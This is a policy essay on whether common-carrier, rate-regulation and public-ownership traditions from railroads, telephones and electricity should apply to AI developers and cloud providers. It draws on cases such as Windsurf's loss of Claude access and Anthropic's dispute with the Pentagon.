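| Serve all comers | Accept anyone who asks for the service it offers and pays for it | Turn people away when it is full, or when they want something it doesn't offer |
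| Charge reasonable rates | Keep charges within what a court or commission accepts as fair | Earn a profit |
| Avoid undue discrimination | Treat customers alike when their business is alike | Charge less where a customer really costs less to serve |
| Publish the terms | Post rates and rules in advance and follow them | Change them after giving notice |

Most disputes concern discrimination, because no two customers are exactly alike. A railroad may charge less per ton for a full carload of flour than for ten sacks, since the carload costs less to handle. But it may not give a mill a lower carload rate than competing mills get just because the railroad owns shares in it.

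### Inns, docks and grain elevators

By the fourteenth century, English courts required innkeepers to serve the public, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), which urges Congress to extend the duty to AI models. John Holt, England's chief justice, gave the usual reasoning in 1701. Innkeepers and blacksmiths offered their trade to the public, so a traveller could sue an innkeeper who had a spare room and turned him away, even if there was another inn in town, and a customer could sue a blacksmith who refused to shoe his horse.

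Judges later also based the duty to serve on monopoly. In 1810 an English court ordered the London Dock Company to store wine at reasonable rates, because importers who wanted to postpone paying import duty had to use its warehouses. Holt's reasoning would cover any company that sells access to an AI model, however many competitors it has, while the reasoning in the dock case would cover only a company that customers can't avoid.

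The US Supreme Court drew on both ideas in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen elevators that stored it and agreed on prices each year. Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the elevators, argued that the cap took their property. The Court ruled against them by seven to two, holding that owners who put property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control. Justice Stephen Field argued in dissent that the public has an interest in almost every business, so the principle had no obvious limit. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI still has to answer this objection.

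### How the 1887 Act failed

Congress put all four parts of the duty into the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Railroads had to charge reasonable rates, publish them and follow them, and could not give rebates or undue preferences. The Act also banned charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one on the same line, but the ban applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".

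The new Interstate Commerce Commission heard complaints, but its orders had no force until a court agreed to enforce them. Railroads often held back their evidence until the case reached a judge, who then considered the case from the beginning.

In May 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the commission power to set future rates. If the commission found 50 cents too high, the railroad could charge 49 and wait for another complaint. In November the Court decided a case from Troy, Alabama, where merchants paid more than merchants in Montgomery for freight that passed through Troy on its way to Montgomery. It held that competition at Montgomery could make the circumstances different enough to allow the higher rate at Troy. Railroads could nearly always point to such competition, so the exception covered most of the cases Congress had wanted to stop. By 1905 the railroads had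 won fifteen of the sixteen commission cases the Court heard.

### What Congress repaired in 1903 and 1910

Rebates survived the 1887 Act because both sides kept them secret, and because a prosecutor had to prove that another shipper had paid more for the same service at about the same time. The Elkins Act of 1903 made any departure from the published rate an offence, so a prosecutor needed only that rate and evidence of what the shipper had paid. It also made the railroad company liable, along with its staff and the shipper who took the rebate. Railroads supported the law because large shippers had been forcing them to give rebates.

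In 1907 a jury found that Standard Oil of Indiana had paid 6 cents per hundred pounds on a rail route where the published rate was 18 cents. The judge, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, counted each of 1,462 carloads as a separate offence and fined the company $29.24 million. An appeals court overturned the fine the next year.

In the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, Congress deleted the phrase about similar circumstances. A railroad that wanted to charge more for a shorter haul now needed the commission's permission. The commission, which had gained the power to set maximum rates in 1906, could also suspend a proposed increase for up to about ten months while it investigated. The railroad had to prove that the increase was reasonable.

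The commission used its new power selectively. Because ships competed for freight between New York and the Pacific coast, the commission let railroads charge up to 25 per cent more to carry goods from around New York to inland western towns than to the coast. The limit was 7 per cent for goods from around Chicago, and railroads could charge nothing extra on goods from the Missouri River, where ships offered no real competition. Railroads now had to prove their claims about competition, whereas shippers had previously had to disprove them.

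### Leasing the telephone network to rivals

The 1910 Act also put telephone companies under the commission, which gave them little attention. In 1934 Congress moved them to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and imposed duties on them that closely followed the railroad law.

Common-carrier duties protected customers much more than competitors. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads did not have to carry every express company, the parcel carriers of the day, as long as someone provided the public with express service. For similar reasons, Bell's refusal to connect with independent exchanges generally did not violate common-carrier rules.

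The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went much further, requiring established local telephone companies to connect with rivals and lease them parts of their networks at prices based on cost. These parts included the wire into a house and the switch that routed calls. A rival could lease every part and sell a complete telephone service without owning any wires.

The companies objected that cost-based prices did not account for risk. Suppose a company builds two experimental lines for $1 million each, and one of them attracts no customers. If rivals can lease the successful line for $1 million, the company recovers only half of the $2 million it spent. Similarly, if a law forced an AI developer to lease a successful model for what its final training run had cost, the price would not cover the failed runs.

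By the end of 2004 the newer companies served about 18 per cent of local lines, and they served roughly half of those lines by leasing the whole service. The FCC ended the duty to lease switches that December, after an appeals court twice struck down its leasing rules. By January 2006 local telephone companies had bought the two largest users of leasing, MCI and AT&T, which was by then mainly a long-distance company. Most of the lasting competition for home telephones came from cable and mobile companies with their own networks.

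Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that scale won and the old AT&T has in key respects reassembled, but it still recommends equal access to computing power and models as the first step in regulating AI. The 1996 Act's more modest rules support that advice better than its leasing requirement does. Companies must still connect their networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switch, and neither rule requires a regulator to work out the cost of every part of a network.

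### How broadband escaped the duty

Net neutrality is common carriage for internet access. Under it, a company that connects people to the internet may not block or slow lawful content, or favour content in return for payment. In 2005 Madison River, a small telephone company, agreed to stop blocking Vonage, which sold cheaper calls over the internet, and paid the government $15,000.

The common carriage duties of 1934 apply to a "telecommunications service" but not to an "information service", which the 1996 Act defines as one that offers the ability to generate, store or process information. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that in 2017 and restored it in 2024. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband is an information service, which ended the national net neutrality rules. The court relied on a 2024 decision in which the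 Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. California's net neutrality law remains in force.

An AI model generates and processes information for its users, so it is more clearly an information service than broadband is. The FCC therefore could not make AI developers common carriers by reinterpreting the existing law, and Congress would have to pass a new one.

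### Sitaraman's account of a utility

Lawmakers can decide which businesses such a law should cover by looking for the features that Sitaraman says utilities have shared. One is weak competition. He lists its signs as including natural monopoly, high switching costs, network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it), and a need for firms in the same layer to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

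Sitaraman also writes that lawmakers wanted utility rules to make companies build reliable service at scale, deal fairly with customers, and support social goals such as universal access. Many of the rules protected one business from another, and some helped the regulated industry grow. He thinks this explains why some people see the whole field as a check on monopoly and others see it as regulatory capture.

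Plenty of ordinary businesses, such as accountants, share his other features, because they sell a service that other firms need and can't resell. The test therefore depends mainly on how badly competition works, which is also the best available answer to Field. Cloud computing meets it more easily than models do. Ramzanali estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, and their customers find it expensive to leave. Closed models are services too, but their owners have kept overtaking one another. Some business customers have built so much around one model that they have little choice, which is Sitaraman's functional monopoly, but others switch easily.

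### Equal terms in the cloud

Ganesh Sitaraman told a Senate forum that cloud companies should serve all comers, treat other firms as they treat their own businesses, and charge uniform public prices (*Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, 2023). He was more tentative about AI models, saying they "could also be subject to such rules".

Uniform prices would be stricter than the railroad rules, which allowed differences that reflected cost. Suppose an AI chip costs a cloud company $1.40 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. A large developer rents chips around the clock for five years at $1.80 an hour. A startup rents by the hour at $3.00, and chips offered that way sit idle 30 per cent of the time, so each hour sold costs the company $2.00. The startup costs 60 cents an hour more to serve but pays $1.20 more, and under the railroad rules the company would have to justify the other 60 cents. The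 Interstate Commerce Commission was strict about this from the start, rejecting in 1887 a 10 per cent discount for coal dealers who took 30,000 tons a year, a volume only the largest could reach.

Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* credits open rate schedules and standard accounts with effectively ending secret railroad deals, though this took Congress until at least 1903. But publishing every price has a drawback in a market with three large sellers, because each can see when another offers a discount and match it. The FCC decided in 1996 to stop long-distance telephone companies from filing their rates partly for this reason. Cloud companies could instead file their large contracts confidentially with a regulator, which could check them for discrimination.

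Shortages raise a harder problem, because equal prices don't help a customer who can't get any chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation which found that a large cloud company had put a startup behind the company's model-developer partner in the queue for leading chips. Railroads faced similar complaints whenever they ran short of coal cars. Suppose a railroad has 90 cars for three equal mines. It sends 30 to one mine to collect coal for its own locomotives and then divides the other 60 equally, so the favoured mine gets 50 cars and the others get 20 each. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the Illinois Central to count its own fuel cars as part of a mine's share, which in this example would give each mine 30. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

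A similar rule for the cloud would count the chips that Google gives its own AI lab. Without such a rule, a cloud company could avoid its duty by moving chips from customers to itself. Common carriers owe the duty only for services they offer to the public, so even this rule would not cover Meta, which mostly uses its chips for its own products.

### Windsurf and the customer who joins a rival

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal includes a sample law modelled on the 1934 Act's ban on discrimination. It would forbid model developers to discriminate unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access, and would treat a developer's own applications as customers. Developers could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. They would have to publish their prices and reasons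 for refusing service.

The main case behind the proposal is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant ran largely on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 it had $100 million in annual recurring revenue. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Within a month Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would cut off most of the startup's direct access to Claude. A spokesperson said Anthropic needed to save capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

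Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic, and railroad law supports the same conclusion. Freight forwarders combined small shipments from many owners to get the cheaper carload rate. The railroads lost some of their higher-priced small-lot business as a result and tried to refuse forwarders the rate. In 1911 the Supreme Court sided with the commission, which had ruled that a railroad could not refuse the rate because of who owned the freight. On that reasoning, a sale to OpenAI would not by itself have made Windsurf a different kind of customer. If Anthropic really was short of capacity, it would have had to spread the shortage across its customers and its own products.

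A rival developer that buys access to Claude can use distillation to improve its own model. Railroads never had this concern, because shipping freight on a railroad did not teach anyone to build one. The sample law has no exemption for distillation. Anthropic would probably argue that a company training a competing model is not similarly situated, and a court might agree. A clearer rule would let developers enforce their bans on distillation but not cut off an application because of who is buying it.

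The damage to Windsurf was limited. OpenAI's planned purchase fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, and another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, with a default based on Claude. Its users had alternatives, unlike shippers in a town with one railroad. But some users left during the dispute, and a cut-off at a few days' notice can do lasting harm to a small company even in a competitive market.

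### Mythos Preview and selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from general sale and gave access to a group of companies that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

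Under Holt's reasoning, a company that has not offered a product to the public owes nobody access to it. A strict duty to serve all comers would have forced Anthropic to sell to everyone or to no one, and either would probably have been worse for security than this kind of release.

A selected list risks favouring some companies over others. The group included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. It also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. There was a good independent reason to choose those three, since much of the world runs on their software, but outsiders can't tell how much the investments mattered. If Anthropic had published its criteria and admitted every organisation that met them, a rejected company would at least have had something specific to appeal against.

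### Requests for weapons

A company can have a duty to serve every customer and still refuse some requests. A railroad that refused to carry explosives for anyone was not discriminating among its customers, and neither is a developer whose model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. The comparison with telephones is misleading here because a telephone company carries what its customers say to one another, whereas a model composes the answer itself, which makes the developer more like a chemist than a carrier.

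Requests are hardest to handle when the right answer depends on who is asking. A vaccine laboratory may need details about a virus that a developer would reasonably refuse to give an anonymous user. Developers therefore have to classify customers as well as requests, and a developer could use this against a competitor by classifying its security software as a hacking tool. The sample law lets developers act against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" but doesn't specify how much evidence they need.

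Railroads lost much of their freedom to refuse dangerous freight. In the 1970s, several did not want to carry spent nuclear fuel as common carriers. A federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that they had to accept it if the shipper met federal safety standards, and that they could not refuse it solely because they considered it too dangerous. The ruling depended on detailed standards that agencies had already set for packing and moving the fuel. No American agency has set comparable binding standards for AI models' answers. Until one does, requiring developers to answer every lawful request would remove the main safeguard, their freedom to refuse, without replacing it.

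### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government demanded something close to a common carrier's duty from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the Pentagon wanted four developers to let it use their AI models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a contract worth up to $200 million, and an official conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult.

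Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using them, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

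Courts have divided over these measures. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

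On 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry about AI models shutting down during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018.

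Ordinary common carriage would not have settled the original dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, and limits that apply to every customer are not discrimination. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that sellers of technology often restrict its use, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon did so by signing a contract with OpenAI. A rule requiring developers to permit all lawful uses, like the net neutrality rule for lawful content, would have overridden Anthropic's limits. But the government would have written that rule while being one of the customers with the most to gain from it.

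The duty to serve might have mattered more for Anthropic as a customer. Chatham House pointed out that Hegseth's order to contractors threatened Anthropic's access to Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips. A law that made cloud companies common carriers could have required Amazon to keep serving Anthropic. But Ramzanali and Rajan's sample law lets a supplier refuse any entity that the federal government has identified as a national security risk. If Congress copied that exemption into a cloud law, an agency could release a company's suppliers from their duty by identifying the company as such a risk.

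### What to exempt and who would decide

These cases suggest that the exemptions need conditions, since a company could otherwise describe almost any refusal as a matter of safety or capacity.

| Reason for refusing service | Condition that would limit abuse |
|---|---|
| Not enough chips | Share the shortage among customers, counting the company's own products |
| Dangerous request | Apply the same published rule to everyone who makes that kind of request |
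| Early release of a risky model | Publish the criteria and admit all who meet them |
| Training a rival model on the answers | Show evidence of the conduct, whoever owns the customer |
| Government order or list | Rest on a specific legal finding that the customer can challenge in court |

A 1961 American law is a model for the last condition. It requires a telephone company to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the line is being used for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court to restore the service.

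Ramzanali and Rajan consider four ways to create a neutrality rule: an act of Congress, an FTC regulation, court orders in antitrust cases, and voluntary promises. They prefer an act of Congress because an FTC regulation would draw immediate lawsuits, antitrust cases proceed one company at a time, and companies have little reason to bind themselves. They leave open whether the FTC, the FCC or a new agency would enforce the law.

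Regulators could divide the work for AI as they did in the nuclear fuel case, where safety agencies set the standards for handling the fuel and the Interstate Commerce Commission enforced the railroads' duty to carry it. An agency that understands biological and security risks could define which AI requests are dangerous, and another could hear complaints about unequal treatment. The second agency would need to act quickly. Windsurf had only days' notice, while the commission's Georgia lumber case took four years. A better model is the power the commission gained in 1910 to suspend rate increases. A similar power over AI would let a regulator keep a customer connected while the developer justified the cut-off.

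The law should also have a size threshold, which the sample law lacks. As drafted, the sample law would put the same duties on a new company selling a small model as on Anthropic, which received 40 per cent of business spending on model access in 2025. The 1996 Act placed the duty to lease on established telephone companies, not on new ones.

Even a well-enforced duty to serve everyone on equal terms would not fully protect rivals when a developer also sells applications. Suppose an answer costs a developer $2 to generate and it charges every application $10, including its own. The $10 for its own application stays within the company, so the answer still costs the company only $2, while a rival must pay the full $10. A regulator that can only order equal treatment would have no grounds to object.

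## Rate regulation and public power

A duty of equal treatment lets a developer charge any price as long as everyone pays the same, whereas under rate regulation a public commission sets the price. Public ownership also puts pressure on prices, because private companies have to justify charging more than a nearby government or cooperative provider.

### Insull's offer

In June 1898, years before most states considered imposing price control, Samuel Insull asked for it in a speech to the National Electric Light Association. He said competition frightened investors and made capital expensive. He wanted one company to have exclusive control of each territory, with public bodies setting its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit" (reprinted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898’s Historic Speech*). He argued that safer investments would lower interest rates, which would lower prices. He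 also preferred a state commission to local control, according to Knowledge Problem's *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*.

City councils granted the franchises at the time, and some threatened to let in a competitor unless the company paid a bribe. Lyon and Wilson (2012) add in *Capture or contract?* that power stations were outgrowing cities. By 1917 a plant of the most cost-efficient size could supply about a third of the people in an average state, so several councils might claim a say over the same generators.

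Wisconsin's 1907 law became the model for other states. According to the Cato Institute's history of electricity regulation, it let the commission set rates, decide whether new companies could enter the market, and control how much plant a utility added and what securities it sold. A city that wanted to end a company's franchise had to buy its assets.

Railroads had offered no such bargain. The 1906 law let the Interstate Commerce Commission replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum rate after a shipper complained, and the railroad had to obey unless a court suspended the order. In 1920 Congress also let the commission set minimum rates, a power that later mattered more.

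### From cost to price

American commissions work out how much money a utility needs in a year, and then set prices that should bring in that amount:

Revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × undepreciated capital)

Depreciation is the part of the original purchase price that customers pay back in a given year. Undepreciated capital, which regulators call the rate base, is the part they have not yet paid back. NARUC, the association of state regulators, adds taxes to this formula and notes that the commission authorises the return but does not guarantee it (*Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*).

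Suppose a company spends $10 billion on an asset that costs $1 billion a year to run, and the commission allows a 10 per cent return. The table shows what the company may collect if the asset lasts 40 years and if it lasts five.

| | 40-year life | 5-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Depreciation | $0.25 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Return on $10 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
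| **First-year requirement** | **$2.25 billion** | **$4.00 billion** |
| Requirement in year three | $2.20 billion | $3.60 billion |
| Still to recover at the start of year three | $9.5 billion | $6.0 billion |

The owners invest the same amount at the same return in both cases, but customers of the short-lived asset pay 78 per cent more in the first year.

Commissions can check a fuel bill fairly easily, but valuing a company's capital caused decades of dispute. In 1898 the Supreme Court held that a railroad was entitled to a fair return on the present value of its property, so engineers argued over what it would cost to rebuild old lines. In 1913 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to value every railroad in the country, which took about twenty years. The Court gave up the rule in 1944 and let regulators choose their own method as long as the result was fair to investors. Most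 regulators now start from what the company originally paid for its property.

### Chips in the rate base

A 40-year life is a reasonable assumption for a dam or a transmission line, but cloud companies expect their servers to last five or six years. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

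Suppose the $10 billion asset is a data centre full of chips. At the start of year three, new chips that do the same work cost $2 billion and need $0.4 billion a year to run. A newcomer that buys them and depreciates them over five years would need $1 billion of revenue in its first year: $0.4 billion for operations, $0.4 billion for depreciation and $0.2 billion for the return. The older company spends $1 billion a year just to run its chips.

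The company's regulated price would still be based on the $3.6 billion in the table. Customers who could leave would buy from the newcomer, and the company would lose their share of the revenue the commission had authorised. Customers who couldn't leave would keep paying more than three times the going price. If the commission wrote off the remaining $6 billion instead, investors would want a return far above 10 per cent before they financed another data centre. A commission that expected this could assume a three-year life from the start, but the first-year revenue requirement would then be $5.3 billion.

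Regulators have usually made the opposite mistake and assumed that equipment would last too long, because spreading its cost over more years keeps current bills low. State commissions and the FCC made telephone companies recover the cost of their equipment over decades, and by the early 1980s the Bell companies still had billions of dollars to recover on equipment that was already out of date. When California opened electricity generation to competition in the 1990s, it let utilities bill customers for plants that could not cover their costs at market prices.

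Cost-based prices also cause problems when rents for existing chips rise, as they did in 2026. The regulated rent would have fallen as customers paid off the chips, so customers would have wanted far more computing than the owner had to sell, and the owner would have had to ration it. This happened with natural gas in the 1970s. Federal regulators had held down the price of gas sold across state lines, and shortages closed schools and factories in the winter of 1976–77.

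### Why a regulated company likes to build

*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) models a profit-seeking monopoly whose regulator limits its rate of return on capital. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of raising money, the company gains from every extra dollar of capital. It therefore uses more capital, and less of everything else, than the cheapest way of producing the same output would require.

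Suppose a utility can either pay contractors $7 million a year for some work or build a $100 million plant that does the work by itself for 40 years. Its investors need a return of 8 per cent, and the commission allows 10. Hiring the contractors is cheaper over the plant's life, but the utility passes their bill on to customers and earns nothing on it. The plant would earn the owners $2 million more than they need in its first year, when customers would pay $12.5 million instead of $7 million.

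Averch and Johnson applied their model to the telephone and telegraph business. They showed that a regulated company can also gain by entering a second regulated market at a loss, because the extra capital raises the total profit regulators allow it to earn. The company could then drive out competitors whose costs are lower than its own.

For decades economists found only weak evidence that utilities overbuild in this way. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examined about forty years of American electricity and gas cases and found that regulators had allowed returns one to five percentage points above what shareholders needed, depending on how that need is estimated. Each extra point of allowed return was associated with 3 to 4 per cent more capital. Customers overpaid by about $7 billion a year on average, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

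Most of that $7 billion came directly from the generous return, with relatively little from overbuilding. The return is generous partly because utilities usually decide when to ask for new rates, so they ask soon after their cost of capital rises and wait when it falls. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions tended to round the allowed return to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. An AI commission that waited for companies to bring cases would have the same timing problem, and AI costs change far more than interest rates do.

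### Whether commissions lowered electricity prices

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first test of whether state commissions reduced electricity prices. They compared states with and without commissions in the early 1920s, adjusting for income, city population, fuel prices and water power. Prices in the regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower, and the difference was statistically weak. Economists had taken for granted that commissions held prices well below what a monopoly would charge, and the paper led many of them to doubt regulation in general.

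Stigler and Friedland's calculation was wrong because they had marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm. Sam Peltzman reran the figures with the original data and reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a fourth. The corrected estimate is much larger than the original but no more statistically certain.

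The comparison also can't show that the commissions caused the price difference. Gregg Jarrell found that the first states to regulate already had low prices, which suggests that states with low prices chose regulation. If so, a comparison made in the 1920s would make the commissions appear responsible for savings that customers already had.

Lyon and Wilson looked at investment instead, using census data from 1902 to 1937. Companies built less under state commissions, though they should have built more if the commissions had protected them from corrupt councils. Lyon and Wilson estimate that the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more generating capacity in 1937 without state regulation. Larger grids need less spare plant, which could explain some of the slowdown, but power sales also grew more slowly, which fits better with companies holding prices up.

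Insull's promise about interest rates held up slightly better. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, studied electric company bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs only a little. Overall, the early evidence suggests that commissions did little to make power cheap. Electricity prices were falling everywhere as generators improved, and a commission that reviewed costs every few years could easily lag behind the decline.

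### Railroads before and after 1980

Under federal regulation, railroads charged more to carry valuable manufactured goods than coal or grain, even where the cost of moving them was similar. This was a reasonable way to spread fixed costs while shippers had no other choice. When trucks arrived, the makers of valuable goods were the customers most able to switch. *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* (Winston, 2005) reports that the railroads' share of freight between cities fell from nearly 70 per cent after the Second World War to 37 per cent by 1975.

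Trucks and the interstate highways would have hurt the railroads under any rules. But the Interstate Commerce Commission often refused to let a railroad cut its prices, apparently to protect other railroads that had not invested in better equipment. In 1961 the Southern Railway wanted to cut its grain rates by more than half for shippers who used its new, larger cars, and the dispute lasted until 1965. Railroads also had to keep running routes that lost money. In the 1970s they earned 2 or 3 per cent on their capital, too little to maintain their track, and several went bankrupt.

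The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own rates, sign private contracts with shippers and abandon lines more easily. By Winston's figures, the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile fell 69 per cent by 2002 after inflation, and rates fell 65 per cent. The Surface Transportation Board (1998), which replaced the old commission, calculated that rates fell 46.4 per cent between 1982 and 1996. Railroads were also carrying a growing share of cheap bulk freight, which by itself lowers the average rate. Winston cites a survey that credits the act with at least a third of the fall in rates, so shippers paid at least 20 per cent less because of it.

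Part of the gain did not last. Real rates rose 30 per cent between 2000 and 2017, according to The Regulatory Review's *U.S. Freight Customers Increasingly Taxed by Higher Rail Rates* (2019). By then mergers had left two large railroads serving most of the East and two serving most of the West. The mergers probably explain some of the increase, although fuel had also become more expensive. According to the industry's own comparison, in the Association of American Railroads' *What Is the Staggers Rail Act of 1980?*, rates were still 46 per cent lower in 2025 than in 1981.

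Congress kept one piece of price control. A shipper may challenge a rate that exceeds 180 per cent of the railroad's variable cost if no other carrier offers effective competition. The rule protects only customers without an alternative and leaves everyone else to bargain. Applying the same threshold to AI would be a mistake, however. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent 175 per cent of its serving cost on training and serving its models combined, excluding most staff costs. A company with heavier training costs would exceed the limit just by covering its costs.

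### Municipal power and the Tennessee Valley yardstick

Cities and towns could also build their own power plants. About 3,000 had done so by the early 1920s, most of them small towns that private companies had neglected. A few competed directly with a private company. Cleveland opened a large municipal plant in 1914 and sold power at no more than three cents per kilowatt-hour, well below its private competitor's price.

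Franklin Roosevelt took up the idea in his 1932 campaign, calling public power a "yardstick" that would show customers whether their private company was overcharging. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created the next year, set its first household price at three cents for each of the first 50 kilowatt-hours a month and two cents for each of the next 150. A family using 50 kilowatt-hours a month, about the national average, paid $1.50, while most American families paid about $2.75. Private companies in neighbouring areas soon cut their own prices and sold much more power.

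The private companies complained that the TVA's rates were an unfair yardstick for their own, and they had a point. The TVA borrowed cheaply, paid no federal income tax, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation, so its price was not what a private company would have needed to charge. But the low price also showed how much more electricity families would use if it were cheap, which no rate case had shown. The private companies had assumed that demand was limited and priced accordingly.

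Public ownership did not protect the TVA from bad investments. It planned seventeen nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, when it expected demand to keep rising, and cancelled eight of them in the early 1980s. Its customers paid much of the cost of the cancelled reactors.

### Lines to the farms

Price control does little for people whom no company wants to serve. Most farms still had no electricity in the early 1930s, because a mile of wire might reach only two or three of them. The Rural Electrification Administration, which Roosevelt set up in 1935, first offered loans to private power companies. The companies would not accept its terms, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*, so the agency lent to cooperatives that farmers formed.

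*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) tracked the effects of the loans on counties through the 1930s. The number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. Crop output and productivity rose in counties that received loans, while businesses outside farming gained much less. The loans' low interest rates made the subsidy look large at the start, but the cooperatives repaid nearly all of the money and the final cost to taxpayers was fairly low.

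Cities, cooperatives and other public bodies still supply about a quarter of American electricity customers. The cooperatives succeeded partly because the technology was mature. A farmers' group could buy standard poles, wire and transformers and expect them to work for decades, and it could often buy power wholesale from a large generator. A cooperative that ran an open-weight model on rented chips would be in a similar position, but one that tried to train a frontier model would not.

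### Public computing for AI

Governments have begun to build or buy computers for AI research. Since January 2024, the US National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers time on government machines and on services that companies donate. In October 2025, the Energy Department announced plans to build a much larger machine, Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025 and plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030. The European Union helped pay for JUPITER in Germany and wants private partners to join it in building up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 advanced chips each.

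The table compares some of these with the roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The conversions are rough, and the two largest entries are plans.

| Machine | Chips | H100 equivalents | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | about 24,000 | about 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | about 100,000 | 100,000–250,000 | 6–15% |
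| Solstice (US, planned) | 100,000 | about 250,000 | 15% |

Google's fleet was larger than OpenAI's, and the private fleets have grown quickly since. A machine smaller than Google's can still be useful, because university researchers with 5,000 good chips can test AI systems in ways that would otherwise require a company's permission.

None of these machines works as a yardstick, though, because they mostly give time to researchers rather than selling it to the public. The TVA affected private prices because a family in Georgia could see what a family in Tennessee was paying. A public data centre would show customers what an hour of chip time should cost if it sold time to ordinary businesses at cost or published its accounts. It would still have to buy chips from Nvidia at Nvidia's price, so its costs would be a yardstick for the cloud companies' profits but not for Nvidia's.

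Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run AI company would add much competition. Investors are already putting a lot of money into the industry, and a government lab would have to bid against private companies for the same engineers and chips. Goldstein and Salib would support a state-run company with a specific aim that private companies are unlikely to pursue. This fits the history fairly well, since public power did the most good where private companies had declined to build.

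A different proposal would have the government own part of the existing companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50 percent stake in the largest AI firms, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with developers about taking stakes or sharing profits. Adam Thierer opposes every version of the idea in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, when competition should decide that. He also argues that broad taxes or general rules could address the concerns behind these proposals.

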